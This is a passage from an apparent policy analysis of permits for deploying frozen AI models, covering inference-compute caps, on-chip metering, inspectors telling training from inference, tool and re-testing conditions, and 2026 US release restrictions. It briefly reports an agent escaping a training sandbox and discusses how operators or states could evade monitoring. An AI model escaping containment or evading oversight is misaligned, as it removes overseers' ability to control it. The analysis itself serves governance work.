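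In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

These figures overstate the gains a permit would still allow, because most of the measured gains involved post-training, which a strict freeze forbids and the MIRI draft bans above 10^23 FLOP per run. But companies would still have an incentive to improve their models. If a treaty limited both pre-training and post-training, the engineers who now work on them could turn to scaffolds, inference and distillation. The gains measured so far come from years when companies were also working on training, so they may understate what companies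 would achieve under a cap.

Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the perplexity cap because a first agreed standard would slow development somewhat, and companies could add further limits later. Kaplan's remedy is to track, alongside loss, the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far it speeds up AI research. The same approach suits a deployment-only permit, since all three can change while the weights stay fixed.

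### Controls on use and ordinary users

Even if the gains are large and no other rule limits them, the permit should not necessarily do so, because conditions on use could do more harm than good. Scher and colleagues themselves expect controls on inference to require more invasive measures than controls on training. A large training run happens in a few data centres, and inspectors can study it without reading anybody's messages. Inference serves hundreds of millions of people, and much of what they type is private.

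Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want rules to leave room for outside use of models, partly because it spreads power and lets the public learn what models can do. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would encourage outside use by limiting the share of a company's computation that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They consider serving customers a relatively safe use of chips, and estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year.

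That plan is safe only if customers' use doesn't feed back into AI development. Larsen and Dean seem aware of this, because their example also includes the share of customer use that the company trains on (2%). A customer who runs a model to do AI research, or to write training data for another company, would be harder to detect.

A permit can avoid much of the intrusion by placing duties on the operator and exempting ordinary amounts of use. Westover and Sheffield's general rule, that activities needing little computation hardly matter, would exempt nearly every private user. It would also exempt most work on scaffolds, where a few hundred dollars can buy a substantial improvement, so a permit that follows the rule would not prevent those gains.

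Suppressing gains could also lead to a sudden jump in capability later. If a permit stopped operators from using better scaffolds, people could still invent them, and whoever broke the agreement first could use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues discuss the same problem for unused training methods and answer that a delay is still worthwhile unless the later jump does more damage than the extra time prevents. For scaffolds, I would add that strict conditions on hosted services would push some users towards open-weight models on their own chips, where nobody monitors them.

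### Whether existing models were still safe to run in late 2026

Scher and colleagues would control inference only once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by being run, or could substantially automate AI development. In August 2025 they judged that existing models had not reached that point, but they saw OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that this was changing and warned that delay could make their plan inadequate.

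By late 2026 the condition about automating AI development was in serious doubt. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Google DeepMind's statements that autumn were mixed. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

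The kind of acceleration matters too. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks a very large part of the acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently, which is what Scher and colleagues fear from automated research.

The evidence on catastrophic harm is less direct. Models given large token budgets had completed AISI's simulated attack on a whole network. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Neither event shows that running an existing model could cause a catastrophe, but the August 2025 judgement was about weaker models and can't be relied on for these.

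An agreement would also have to decide whether "existing" includes models that companies have trained but not released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three such models by December 2026, the latest well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. A permit for every existing model would let Anthropic put its latest unreleased model into use after the cap took effect. By the MIRI team's reasoning, drafters in late 2026 would have needed either controls on inference or a new assessment showing that the models they meant to permit were safe to run.

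### Three aims, three answers

If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, the permit can leave most ordinary use unrestricted. Gains from better use of fixed weights seem likely to taper off before they produce superintelligence, whereas a new model can retain those gains and serve as the starting point for the next model. The permit should therefore focus on the use of existing models to write training data for their successors and to do AI research. Much of this work would happen inside the companies that hold the permits, so regulators should watch the companies' internal use more closely than their customers' use.

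Preventing misuse calls for more control over what customers can do, because a modest gain in one dangerous skill may be enough for an attacker, who can try many times and needs only one attempt to work. But a permit's conditions apply only to models hosted under it. They help most while those models are well ahead of the open-weight models an attacker could download, which gives regulators a further reason to limit distillation into open weights.

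If the goal is to keep competitors equal, the argument for placing conditions on these routes partly reverses. A company with a model trained on 10^25 FLOP before the cap starts well ahead of a newcomer held to 10^24. Extra inference and distillation are two of the few ways the newcomer could catch up, so a strict limit on either could protect the older company's lead. With no limit, the advantage would pass to whoever owned the most chips. Rivals who care mainly about the balance between them would do better to negotiate over total computing capacity than over how much computation a model may use for one answer.

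## Permit conditions on inference compute

A permit condition on how a model is used needs a quantity that the operator can record and an inspector can check. Computation is the obvious choice, since much of the capability gained during use comes from longer reasoning or more attempts. A permit could limit computation per request, per customer or per model.

### What each limit restricts

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
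|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Very long reasoning in a single call | Repeated attempts, and agents that make many calls |
| Computation per customer per day | Long agent runs, repeated sampling, large sets of training data | Work split among several accounts, and the operator's own use |
| Total FLOP per second for one model | The number of copies running at once | Spending all of that computation on one problem |

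A limit per request does little to restrict agents. In AISI's hacking tests, an agent could use 50 million tokens on one attempt. A model that accepts 258,400 tokens per call, like one in Xu's experiment, would need nearly 200 calls to use that many, and each call could comply with the limit.

If a permit instead allows each customer 50 million tokens a day, an attacker gets one such attempt per day. Someone collecting 4 billion tokens of answers, the amount in the earlier distillation example, needs 80 days. But a thousand answers, enough to train s1, would come to only about 5 million tokens at the same length per answer. Customers can also open more accounts. Unless the permit counts the operator's own staff as a customer, it does not restrict the operator's internal research, which matters most if the aim is to prevent superintelligence.

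Under all three limits, an operator can also get more from each token by using a better scaffold. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored far higher in Claude Code than in the older scaffold, at about half the cost.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord raises the more general difficulty that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that includes inference depends on how somebody uses the object. He suggests keeping a high training threshold for most models and adding a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. When he wrote in early 2025, this would have exempted many models from the lower threshold. It would exempt few of the leading ones now, because developers routinely train them to reason.

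### Aguirre's paired caps

The best-known proposal for a hard limit on inference comes from Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent superintelligence by capping two quantities:

- **Total computation:** at most 10^27 FLOP may go into any output of an AI model, including the model's training.
- **Speed:** an AI system may run at no more than 10^20 FLOP per second.

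Both figures are starting points that governments could adjust. Operators would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

The speed cap equals the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s. At two operations per weight for each token, a model that uses 37 billion weights per token could process

10^20 / (2 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^9 tokens per second

if the chips were fully used. That is enough for 27 of AISI's largest hacking attempts every second. The cap might slow a runaway process in which AI improves itself, which is Aguirre's main concern, but it would not noticeably restrict a criminal.

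A system running at the maximum permitted speed would reach the total cap of 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, so it could not work on a single output indefinitely. Without the total cap, an operator could make up for a low speed by running the system longer.

Aguirre's method of counting compute closes a gap in the MIRI draft. He would count every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of any model that supplied data. If a teacher took 10^25 FLOP to train, every student distilled from it would be counted as using at least 10^25 FLOP, even if its own training took only 10^21. However, the count stops wherever a person has made "a significant change to the input". Aguirre does not define "significant", so a developer whose staff edited the teacher's answers could argue that the count should restart from zero.

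In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes enforcing the caps by having chips meter their own computation. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and accept signed instructions from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold it. The governor would license a set amount of computation, and the chip would stop once it had used that amount. Chips could also refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, which would limit cluster size. Several governments could share control by requiring a signature from each. The requirement would apply to clusters of 10^18 FLOP per second or more, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

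Aguirre writes that the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as still requiring research and development. An H100 counts its own operations, but NVIDIA designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, then another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The two accounts are compatible if the first version is only for owners who cooperate, but a treaty between rivals could not assume cooperation.

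### Declaring an inference budget

A milder option is to make providers disclose how much inference they allow. In a poster for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Caparelli Piochi proposes that a provider declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call. The provider would sign this figure as part of its service's technical specification and keep logs that auditors could check. The requirement would not depend on any research breakthrough, and the European Union could add it to its code of practice for general-purpose models.

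The declaration shows evaluators how large a budget to test, but it does not limit anything. A permit could make the declared figure a limit by requiring the holder to get approval before raising it.

Its main weakness is that it covers only single calls. Caparelli Piochi notes that one agent task can involve hundreds of calls and use more computation in total than the model's training did. The second claim holds only for extreme cases. Processing 50 million tokens with a model like DeepSeek-V3.1 takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of its training compute. A budget for a whole task would be more informative, but the scaffold often runs on the customer's computer, so the provider may see only separate requests and be unable to tell where one task ends and the next begins.

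### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

A regulator's ability to enforce limits like these depends on the available technology. In *Beyond Training*, published in September 2026, Ansari rates twenty ways to govern inference. Six monitor use, seven verify that the monitoring is truthful, and seven restrict what users or operators can do.

| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 15 | Counting tokens, identifying account holders, limiting each customer's rate of use |
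| Two to three years away | 2 | Running a model in a sealed part of a chip that can prove what it ran |
| Five to ten years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

"Deployable now" means that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology, not that a regulator could trust the results. For example, all four providers in the study count tokens and limit usage rates, but they do so for billing and to ration scarce chips. A government that used those counts would be relying on the providers' own records.

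Ansari based the ratings on research papers and on product documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, saved in May 2026. Where the evidence conflicted, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Ansari searched the documentation by keyword and did not read all of it, since Amazon's guide alone is about 4,800 pages.

A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two. The weighted kappa is 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The unweighted kappa, which treats a one-step difference as a full disagreement, is 0.53. With only seven cases, one changed rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13, so this is modest support for the ratings.

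Ansari then asked which mechanisms would still work against someone trying to defeat them. The analysis covers developers, operators, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of skill and resources. No second rater checked this part. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against an unskilled user. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and only three give partial protection: the sealed part of the chip, cryptographic signatures on a model's tool calls, and rate limits.

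Most of the mechanisms work only if the operator is honest. A state with its own data centre can switch off the filters and report whatever token counts it likes. Ansari gives rate limits partial credit because an operator must still go through a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a government with enough chips doesn't need a platform.

Existing technology may therefore be enough to start with for a national regulator supervising companies. A treaty also has to cover the governments that sign it, so it needs inspectors who do not rely on what the operator tells them.

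### Telling inference from training

The MIRI draft provides for such inspectors, though their main task is to detect forbidden training. Scher and colleagues would let them stay on site, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure each data centre's power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared work to check whether they got the same result.

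The clearest physical difference between training and inference is how much the chips communicate. In ordinary large-scale training, groups of chips process different data and must combine their corrections to the weights at every step. For a model with 671 billion weights, a full set of 16-bit corrections is about 10^13 bits, which takes about seven minutes to send over a 25-gigabit-per-second link. A training run has many thousands of steps. In inference, the groups can answer different users without communicating with each other. A 5,000-token answer is about 20 kilobytes of text, which the same link sends in a few millionths of a second.

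Scher and colleagues would use this difference to prevent training as well as detect it. If inspectors allow only slow cables between groups of chips, the groups can serve users but can't easily train a large model together. The cables within each group must stay fast because a large model does not fit on one chip. The draft would also let inspectors limit the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision where that helps separate permitted from prohibited work.

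Developers could respond with training methods that need less communication. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on 2025 algorithms, and the draft restricts research on training that could escape monitoring.

Another option is software that recognises training from its use of power, memory and networks. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for such software on undisguised jobs in cloud data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it on jobs disguised to avoid detection. Even with 95% accuracy, it would produce many false alarms. If one job in a hundred is training, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, only 16% of the jobs it flags will be training.

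### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it is inference. The model has to generate answers before it can be trained on them. Suppose it generates ten answers for every one it is trained on. For each token of the chosen answer, generation takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations per weight and training takes 6, so 77% of the computation is inference.

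The chips that generate the answers can run in separate groups, as they would when serving customers, because they send back short pieces of text and only occasionally receive new weights. A cable too slow for ordinary training would delay each update by only some minutes. The update itself needs fast connections but can run on far fewer chips.

The MIRI draft classes all of this as training, but inspectors still have to detect it. Under a strict freeze, the best evidence would be a change in the weights. Inspectors could keep a reference copy of the permitted model and rerun a random sample of requests on it. If the operator had recorded the settings, a different answer would suggest that the weights had changed, although small numerical differences between chips can also alter an answer. Under a partial freeze, a change in the weights would not by itself show a violation, since the operator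 is allowed to train up to a limit.

Inspectors also could not learn from this check what the unchanged model was working on. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. A model with the same weights and similar network traffic could be used for a chatbot, for AI research or for generating training data for another developer.

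### Open-weight models on 16 chips

Permit conditions bind a permit holder, but an open-weight model has no permit holder once people can download it. Caparelli Piochi would have the developer describe the model's behaviour at large inference budgets in its published documentation, which would inform users without restricting them. If people run the model on rented chips, the cloud company could take the permit holder's place, identify its customers and limit their use. If they run it on privately owned chips, the only remaining limit in the MIRI draft is on the size of the cluster.

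The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. It rates one H100 at 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so the whole cluster is rated at 1.58 × 10^16. Suppose the owner runs an open-weight model like DeepSeek-V3.1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, and keeps the chips at 30% of their rated speed. The cluster then processes

0.3 × 1.58 × 10^16 / (2 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 64,000 tokens per second,

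or about 5.5 billion tokens a day. The real figure would usually be lower, because chips that write text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and long conversations need extra computation.

Even so, 5.5 billion tokens a day is enough for 110 of AISI's largest hacking attempts. The cluster could also produce a training set the size of the one in the distillation example, 4 billion tokens, in less than a day. At a tenth of this speed, it could still make 11 attempts a day or produce the training set in about a week.

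Lowering the limit would not help much. Scher and colleagues mention eight chips as a possible alternative, which would halve these numbers. Holding an owner to one attempt a day would require a limit of about a seventh of a single H100, and inspectors may already struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100 chips. The 16-chip limit works for training because a forbidden run would take about two years on that many chips, whereas useful inference takes hours.

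Inference is also easier to divide than training. Ten owners with 16 chips each can't easily train one large model over ordinary internet connections, but they can each make a tenth of the attempts at a problem and compare results by email. The draft forbids splitting up chips to evade monitoring, but these owners would produce almost no network traffic that could be used to detect them.

Ord answers such worries by arguing that open weights matter less when each user has to pay for heavy inference, which makes the models less useful to the public and less dangerous.

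By contrast, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains (2026)* argues that extra inference compute narrows the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones, so malicious users may not need to bypass a closed model's safeguards.

Ord is probably right about mass use, and the 2026 paper is probably right about single valuable targets. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did this by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. That price would deter someone with a casual interest, but not a criminal group or a government. Limits on hosted models hinder such attackers only to the extent that hosted models are better than the ones attackers can download.

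### Costs to users and their privacy

A daily limit per customer could be high enough that most people wouldn't notice it. Ansari lists Anthropic's published limits for business customers, which range from 30,000 input tokens per minute in the lowest tier to as much as 10 million in the highest. Over a full day, that is 43 million and 14.4 billion tokens. A permit limit of 50 million tokens a day would therefore barely affect the lowest tier but cut the highest tier's allowance by more than 99%.

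The customers who lost out would include software companies and scientists as well as attackers. A hospital searching for drug interactions and a criminal searching for software faults may use the same number of tokens. If the regulator granted exemptions, someone would have to find out what each heavy user was doing.

Counting tokens is not very intrusive in itself, because providers already do it for billing. Aguirre argues similarly that metered chips could report how much they computed without revealing data or models, and that only a few large companies would have to take part. Still, he expects objections about surveillance and concedes that the scheme would look much like a nationalisation of computation.

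Enforcing a limit per customer is more intrusive because the provider has to know whether two accounts belong to the same person. Judging whether heavy use is dangerous means reading requests, which Ansari compares to the surveillance of communications. It is not settled whether privacy law in Europe or the United States would allow this on the scale enforcement needs. A permit could reduce the intrusion by requiring identity checks only above a certain level of use and letting providers read requests only after some other sign of danger.

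A cap on a model's total speed needs no information about individual users, but it affects all of them. If a popular model reached its cap, the operator would have to make people wait, shorten the model's reasoning or raise prices. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens already appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A training cap would ease the resulting shortage somewhat by freeing chips for inference, but a tight cap on speed would cancel that benefit.

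### Limits in a period of fast growth

Rapid growth in the hardware would also complicate any fixed limit. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year, while the raw speed of its AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw speed therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as before.

This is a problem for limits expressed in FLOP per second, such as Aguirre's cap and the 16-chip rule. If the same improvement continued for five years, a cluster at the limit could do about 17 times as much work (1.77^5) without exceeding the limit. The MIRI draft would slow this growth by restricting research on better chips, and its technical body could lower the limit. But the draft's chip rating leaves out memory speed, which often determines how fast a model can generate text.

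A limit on tokens per customer does not loosen when chips get faster, but total permitted use still grows with the number of customers, as does the work of checking who they are. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the computing hardware produced over the following two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable models of late 2026. At that scale, a regulator could not investigate every customer who ran a few agents all day, so it would have to concentrate on the largest users, including the permit holders themselves.

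## Permit conditions on tools and repeat testing

Limits on computation apply regardless of what a model is connected to. An operator can use the same million tokens on a long conversation or on an agent that runs programs and visits websites. A regulator who cares about the difference has to decide whether a permit covers only the model or the whole system around it.

### One model as a chat service and as an agent

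A regulator may want to know whether a model could break into a company's network. In a chat service, the model can explain an attack and write code for it, but a person has to run the code, copy back the error message and ask again. If the same model runs as an agent with code execution and web access, it can run the code itself, read the error and try something else, thousands of times if its budget allows. AISI's simulated network attack needed a budget of at least 30 million tokens, far more text than a person could pass back and forth by hand.

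A permit for the model applies equally to the chat service and the agent. If the regulator judges the model by what the agent can do, a fairly safe chat service becomes illegal. Judging it by the chat service makes the agent legal too. A permit for the system can allow the chat service and restrict the agent.

System permits are harder to enforce, because turning one system into another can take as little as Xu's 49 lines of code. Any customer who can send requests from a program can build an agent around a chat model, so a permit for a chat service restricts little unless the operator also blocks automated access. Even then, it doesn't limit what someone who has the weights can build. A regulator therefore needs a model permit that covers whether the owner may publish the weights and how well the owner must guard them, and a system permit that covers what an operator may offer.

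No regulator could examine every product built on a popular model, so system permits would have to cover broad classes of products, such as chat without tools, agents confined to an isolated computer, and agents with internet access.

### Tools, approvals and logs

Conditions on a system apply partly to the model's owner and partly to the business that builds on the model, two roles that Ansari treats as separate.

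| Condition | Model's owner | Business that builds on the model |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | Controls the tools it hosts and can refuse requests that mention others | Limits what its own tools can reach |
| Approval for high-risk actions | Asks for approval in its own products only | Pauses the scaffold until a person agrees |
| Logs of agent activity | Records prompts and replies | Records actions and their results |
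| Fresh tests after a change | Tests the model with strong scaffolds and the largest budget on offer | Reports changes and tests its own system |

The list of tools has to specify what each tool can access, such as which files, which websites and whose accounts. Names alone would achieve little, because a single tool that runs commands, like the one in Xu's scaffold, lets a model do most of what a programmer can. The owner can check part of this, because a scaffold normally sends the model a description of every tool, but cannot check that the description is accurate. The business therefore has to be responsible for tools that run on its own computers.

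A person gives approval just before the scaffold carries out an action, and the owner usually cannot see this happen. Nobody can sensibly review thousands of steps, so the condition should cover a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as paying money, deleting records or changing who has access to a system. This protects users from an agent's mistakes but does not stop an attacker, who will approve every step of the attack.

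Logs let an investigator reconstruct what happened, though they do not prevent it. The owner's log shows what the model wrote and the business's log shows what the scaffold did, so an investigator needs a shared task number to match them. Both logs will contain customers' private information, so a permit would have to limit who can read them and how long the companies keep them.

The hardest part of repeat testing is deciding which changes should require a new test. Software companies change their products every day, and a full test each time would stop them from fixing faults. Reasonable triggers would be a new kind of access, such as the first connection to the internet, or a tenfold increase in the largest budget a customer can choose. A jump in the system's score on a standard benchmark could also be a trigger, if the benchmark is large enough that random noise wouldn't set off a test.

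### Scaffolds and re-testing in the EU Code of Practice

The closest existing rules to these conditions are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety and security chapter gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model began on 2 August 2026, a year after the underlying rules (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

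The chapter covers models, not systems, but it still requires developers to consider much of the system around a model, including the software into which others may foreseeably build it and the computing resources available when people use it. Versions of a model with access to different tools count as versions of the same model.

The testing rules require developers to use up-to-date methods to bring out what the model can do, for example by adjusting its computing budget, scaffold and tools. Developers must be at least as skilled at this as the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it with scaffolds and tools equivalent to those they expect in real use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' testing with this standard and lists hacking tests with flexible token limits among the reported practices.

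After release, a developer must update its risk report to the Commission's AI Office when the grounds for considering the model safe have materially weakened. The examples include:

- access to additional tools, more inference compute or further post-training;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a development elsewhere that suggests the original assessment was materially wrong.

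If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It must also send an update on its most capable models every six months, unless their capabilities are unchanged or another exception applies. These rules would cover most of what a deployment-only permit needs. A prompting method published by an outsider could count as a development elsewhere, even though nobody has changed the model.

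The owner of a frozen model could claim the exception for unchanged capabilities because the weights are the same, but only a new test would show whether people can now do more with the model. A permit should require that test before the exception applies.

Such triggers fit naturally in companies' own safety frameworks. METR (2025) has written a template, based partly on the EU chapter, that companies could adapt. It defines points during development and deployment for light and full tests, and it includes safety margins.

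The EU chapter does little to reach businesses that build on a model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, the main sign that such a business has taken on a developer's duties is that it modified the model using more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than three times the MIRI draft's limit for any training run. A business that writes a much better scaffold uses no training compute. The model's developer has to anticipate the scaffold, but only has to describe what it knows about how others have integrated the model.

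A developer can also use a model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 as a safe reference without fully assessing it, if the developer knows the model well and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model that scores no higher than the reference, and has no differences likely to add risk, is then exempt from several duties, including outside testing. This avoids pointless work. But if a new scaffold made the old model dangerous, every model that relied on the comparison would need review, and the developer would have six months to find a new reference or meet the full requirements.

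### ControlAI's application licence

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would put a duty on the business directly. The campaign group proposes that national AI safety institutes become regulators and issue three licences:

- **Training licence:** for developers who train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.
- **Compute licence:** for data centres and cloud companies with more than 10^17 FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100 H100s.
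- **Application licence:** for developers who build applications on a licensed model.

The application licence is close to a system permit. It is mainly meant to check changes that make the model more capable, and approval would be automatic for an application with "no significant capability upgrades". Most businesses would avoid a long wait, since applications such as a shop's chatbot rarely make a model better at anything dangerous.

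ControlAI does not define "significant" or specify who measures the upgrade. A developer may not know whether an upgrade is significant. Few people would have guessed how much Claude Opus 4.5 would gain on CORE-Bench from a change of scaffold. Some developers would misclassify their own applications, but if the regulator tested every application, approval would no longer be automatic. A workable version would automatically approve certain classes of application, such as those without code execution or internet access, and require tests only for the rest.

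ControlAI also proposes bans that would apply to models of any size. An AI system could not access outside systems or networks, even with its owner's permission, if the regulator considered the access unsafe. The regulator could therefore impose a tool condition on anyone. Another ban would stop AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, it would forbid the automated scaffold searches described earlier, along with much ordinary programming in which an AI assistant helps write an AI product.

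### Old models in the MIRI draft

Article XIII of the MIRI draft, the review article, is meant to keep the treaty's limits up to date. It lets the coalition's technical body require tests of models "created via declared training or post-training". The results help the body decide whether to revise the limits on training, chip clusters and research, and the rules for verifying how people use chips.

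In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues give a broader reason for testing, which is that a new prompting method could make "an old AI" perform much better on some critical measure, so the technical body has reason to follow progress in elicitation. They also envisage tests to check that AIs are not becoming dangerously capable in particular fields.

The article does not provide for this. A model that nobody has trained since the agreement began has no declared training run, so on a plain reading the technical body cannot require a test of it. Fine-tuning an old model in a declared run brings it under review, but building a far better scaffold for it does not, which gives owners a small reason to prefer scaffolds.

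The technical body could still download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission. It would need the owner's cooperation to test a closed model. The draft also gives the body no explicit power to withdraw an old model that fails. If delay would be dangerous, the body's head can immediately tighten the training limits, the cluster limit or the research rules for 30 days, but none of these measures stops an operator from running an existing model. The two leading states could amend the agreement at any time, and a conference would review it every three years, while an automated search can improve a scaffold in hours or days.

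The gap therefore looks real, though it is easy to close. The article could cover any model running on monitored chips, even one that hasn't been trained since the agreement began, and could let the technical body suspend a hosted model or restrict its tools. Computing costs would not be an obstacle. If a test made ten attempts at each of 100 hard tasks, at $10 per attempt (the average for AISI's largest hacking attempts), testing one model would cost $10,000. Testing all 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025 would cost at most $1 million. Skilled staff would be a tighter constraint than money, since under the EU chapter at least 20 working days is appropriate for testing most of the serious risks.

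### Release conditions in the United States in 2026

In 2026 the United States showed how quickly a government can put conditions on deployment. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

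The order forced Anthropic to remove both models from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Later that month the department let selected partners use Mythos again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

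These conditions governed who could use a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the letter applied to two named models and not to their outputs. The letter also did not distinguish between kinds of system. The Brennan Center (2026) explains that Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, yet the letter restricted both. A system permit could have set different terms for each version.

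An executive order earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which the administration could not lawfully have created without a statute authorizing it. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but kept it secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the framework as a licensing system in practice and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. They also cannot tell whether a company must return for another test when it adds tools or raises a budget.

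The Center for American Progress describes the covered models as those that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced models. This definition moves with the frontier, so as new models appear, an older one falls out of coverage even if better scaffolds are making it more capable. A treaty that caps training would need a fixed standard of danger instead.

The episode is good evidence that a government can restrict a hosted model within days and that companies will comply. It is weaker evidence that a government can target such a restriction precisely. Two public services went offline as a result of a rule about nationality, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship.

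### How long a test result stays valid

No test can set an upper limit on a model's capability, because a test shows only what the model can do with the best scaffold available to the testers. Somebody may build a better scaffold the next day, and a criminal who does so will not publish it. This is the main objection to all re-testing, but a permit requires only confidence that the model will stay below a dangerous level until the next test.

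Safety margins and expiry dates can provide some of that confidence if regulators set them together. Suppose a test finds capability c, and the regulator multiplies it by a factor u for what the testers probably missed. If better use of the unchanged model multiplies its capability by g each year, the permit can safely last T years as long as

c × u × g^T < d,

where d is the dangerous level.

AISI's time horizons give a rough illustration. The best models could complete hacking and software tasks that take a person about 14 hours. Suppose the regulator sets the dangerous level at 40 hours and u at 1.5. The maximum permit length is then about 11 months if g is 2, less than six months if g is 4, and about three and a half years if g is 1.2.

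Nobody knows g for a frozen model, and the researchers working with SaferAI lacked the data to estimate it. Testing the same weights each year with that year's best scaffolds would provide those data. A regulator could start with short permits and lengthen them if the gains were small. Comparisons over time would need consistent methods, and the UK AI Security Institute has called for testers to share tools and norms for drawing out what models can do.

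Expiry dates also shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the model's owner. To renew a permit, the owner has to show that the model is still safe, whereas to withdraw a permanent permit, the regulator has to show that the model has become dangerous. The disadvantage is that hospitals and other businesses may depend on the model by the time the permit expires, which will put the regulator under pressure to renew it. Permit terms could reduce that pressure by letting the regulator renew the permit for a narrower set of tools instead of choosing between full approval and a ban.

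A margin based on steady growth fails if progress comes in a jump, as it did when Kojima and colleagues tried the step-by-step phrase. Developers now train models to reason this way, so another jump of that size seems unlikely on ordinary tasks, but the large gains on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that jumps may still happen on unfamiliar ones. Permits therefore need to require re-testing soon after a major public discovery, as well as on fixed dates. Public leaderboards would be an easy way to spot many such discoveries, though not those that attackers keep secret.

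None of this works for open weights, because allowing an owner to publish them in effect grants a permit with no end date. In the formula, T then has no limit, and no margin is large enough unless the gains eventually stop. The test before publication should therefore be much stricter than the test for hosting the same model.

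## Permit conditions on training with model outputs

A re-test shows what an old model can do, but the model's outputs can also improve a new model that nobody has tested. Drafters who want to control this have four main options:

- **Ban:** nobody may train a model on a capped model's outputs.
- **Disclosure:** a developer may do so but must state which model wrote the data.
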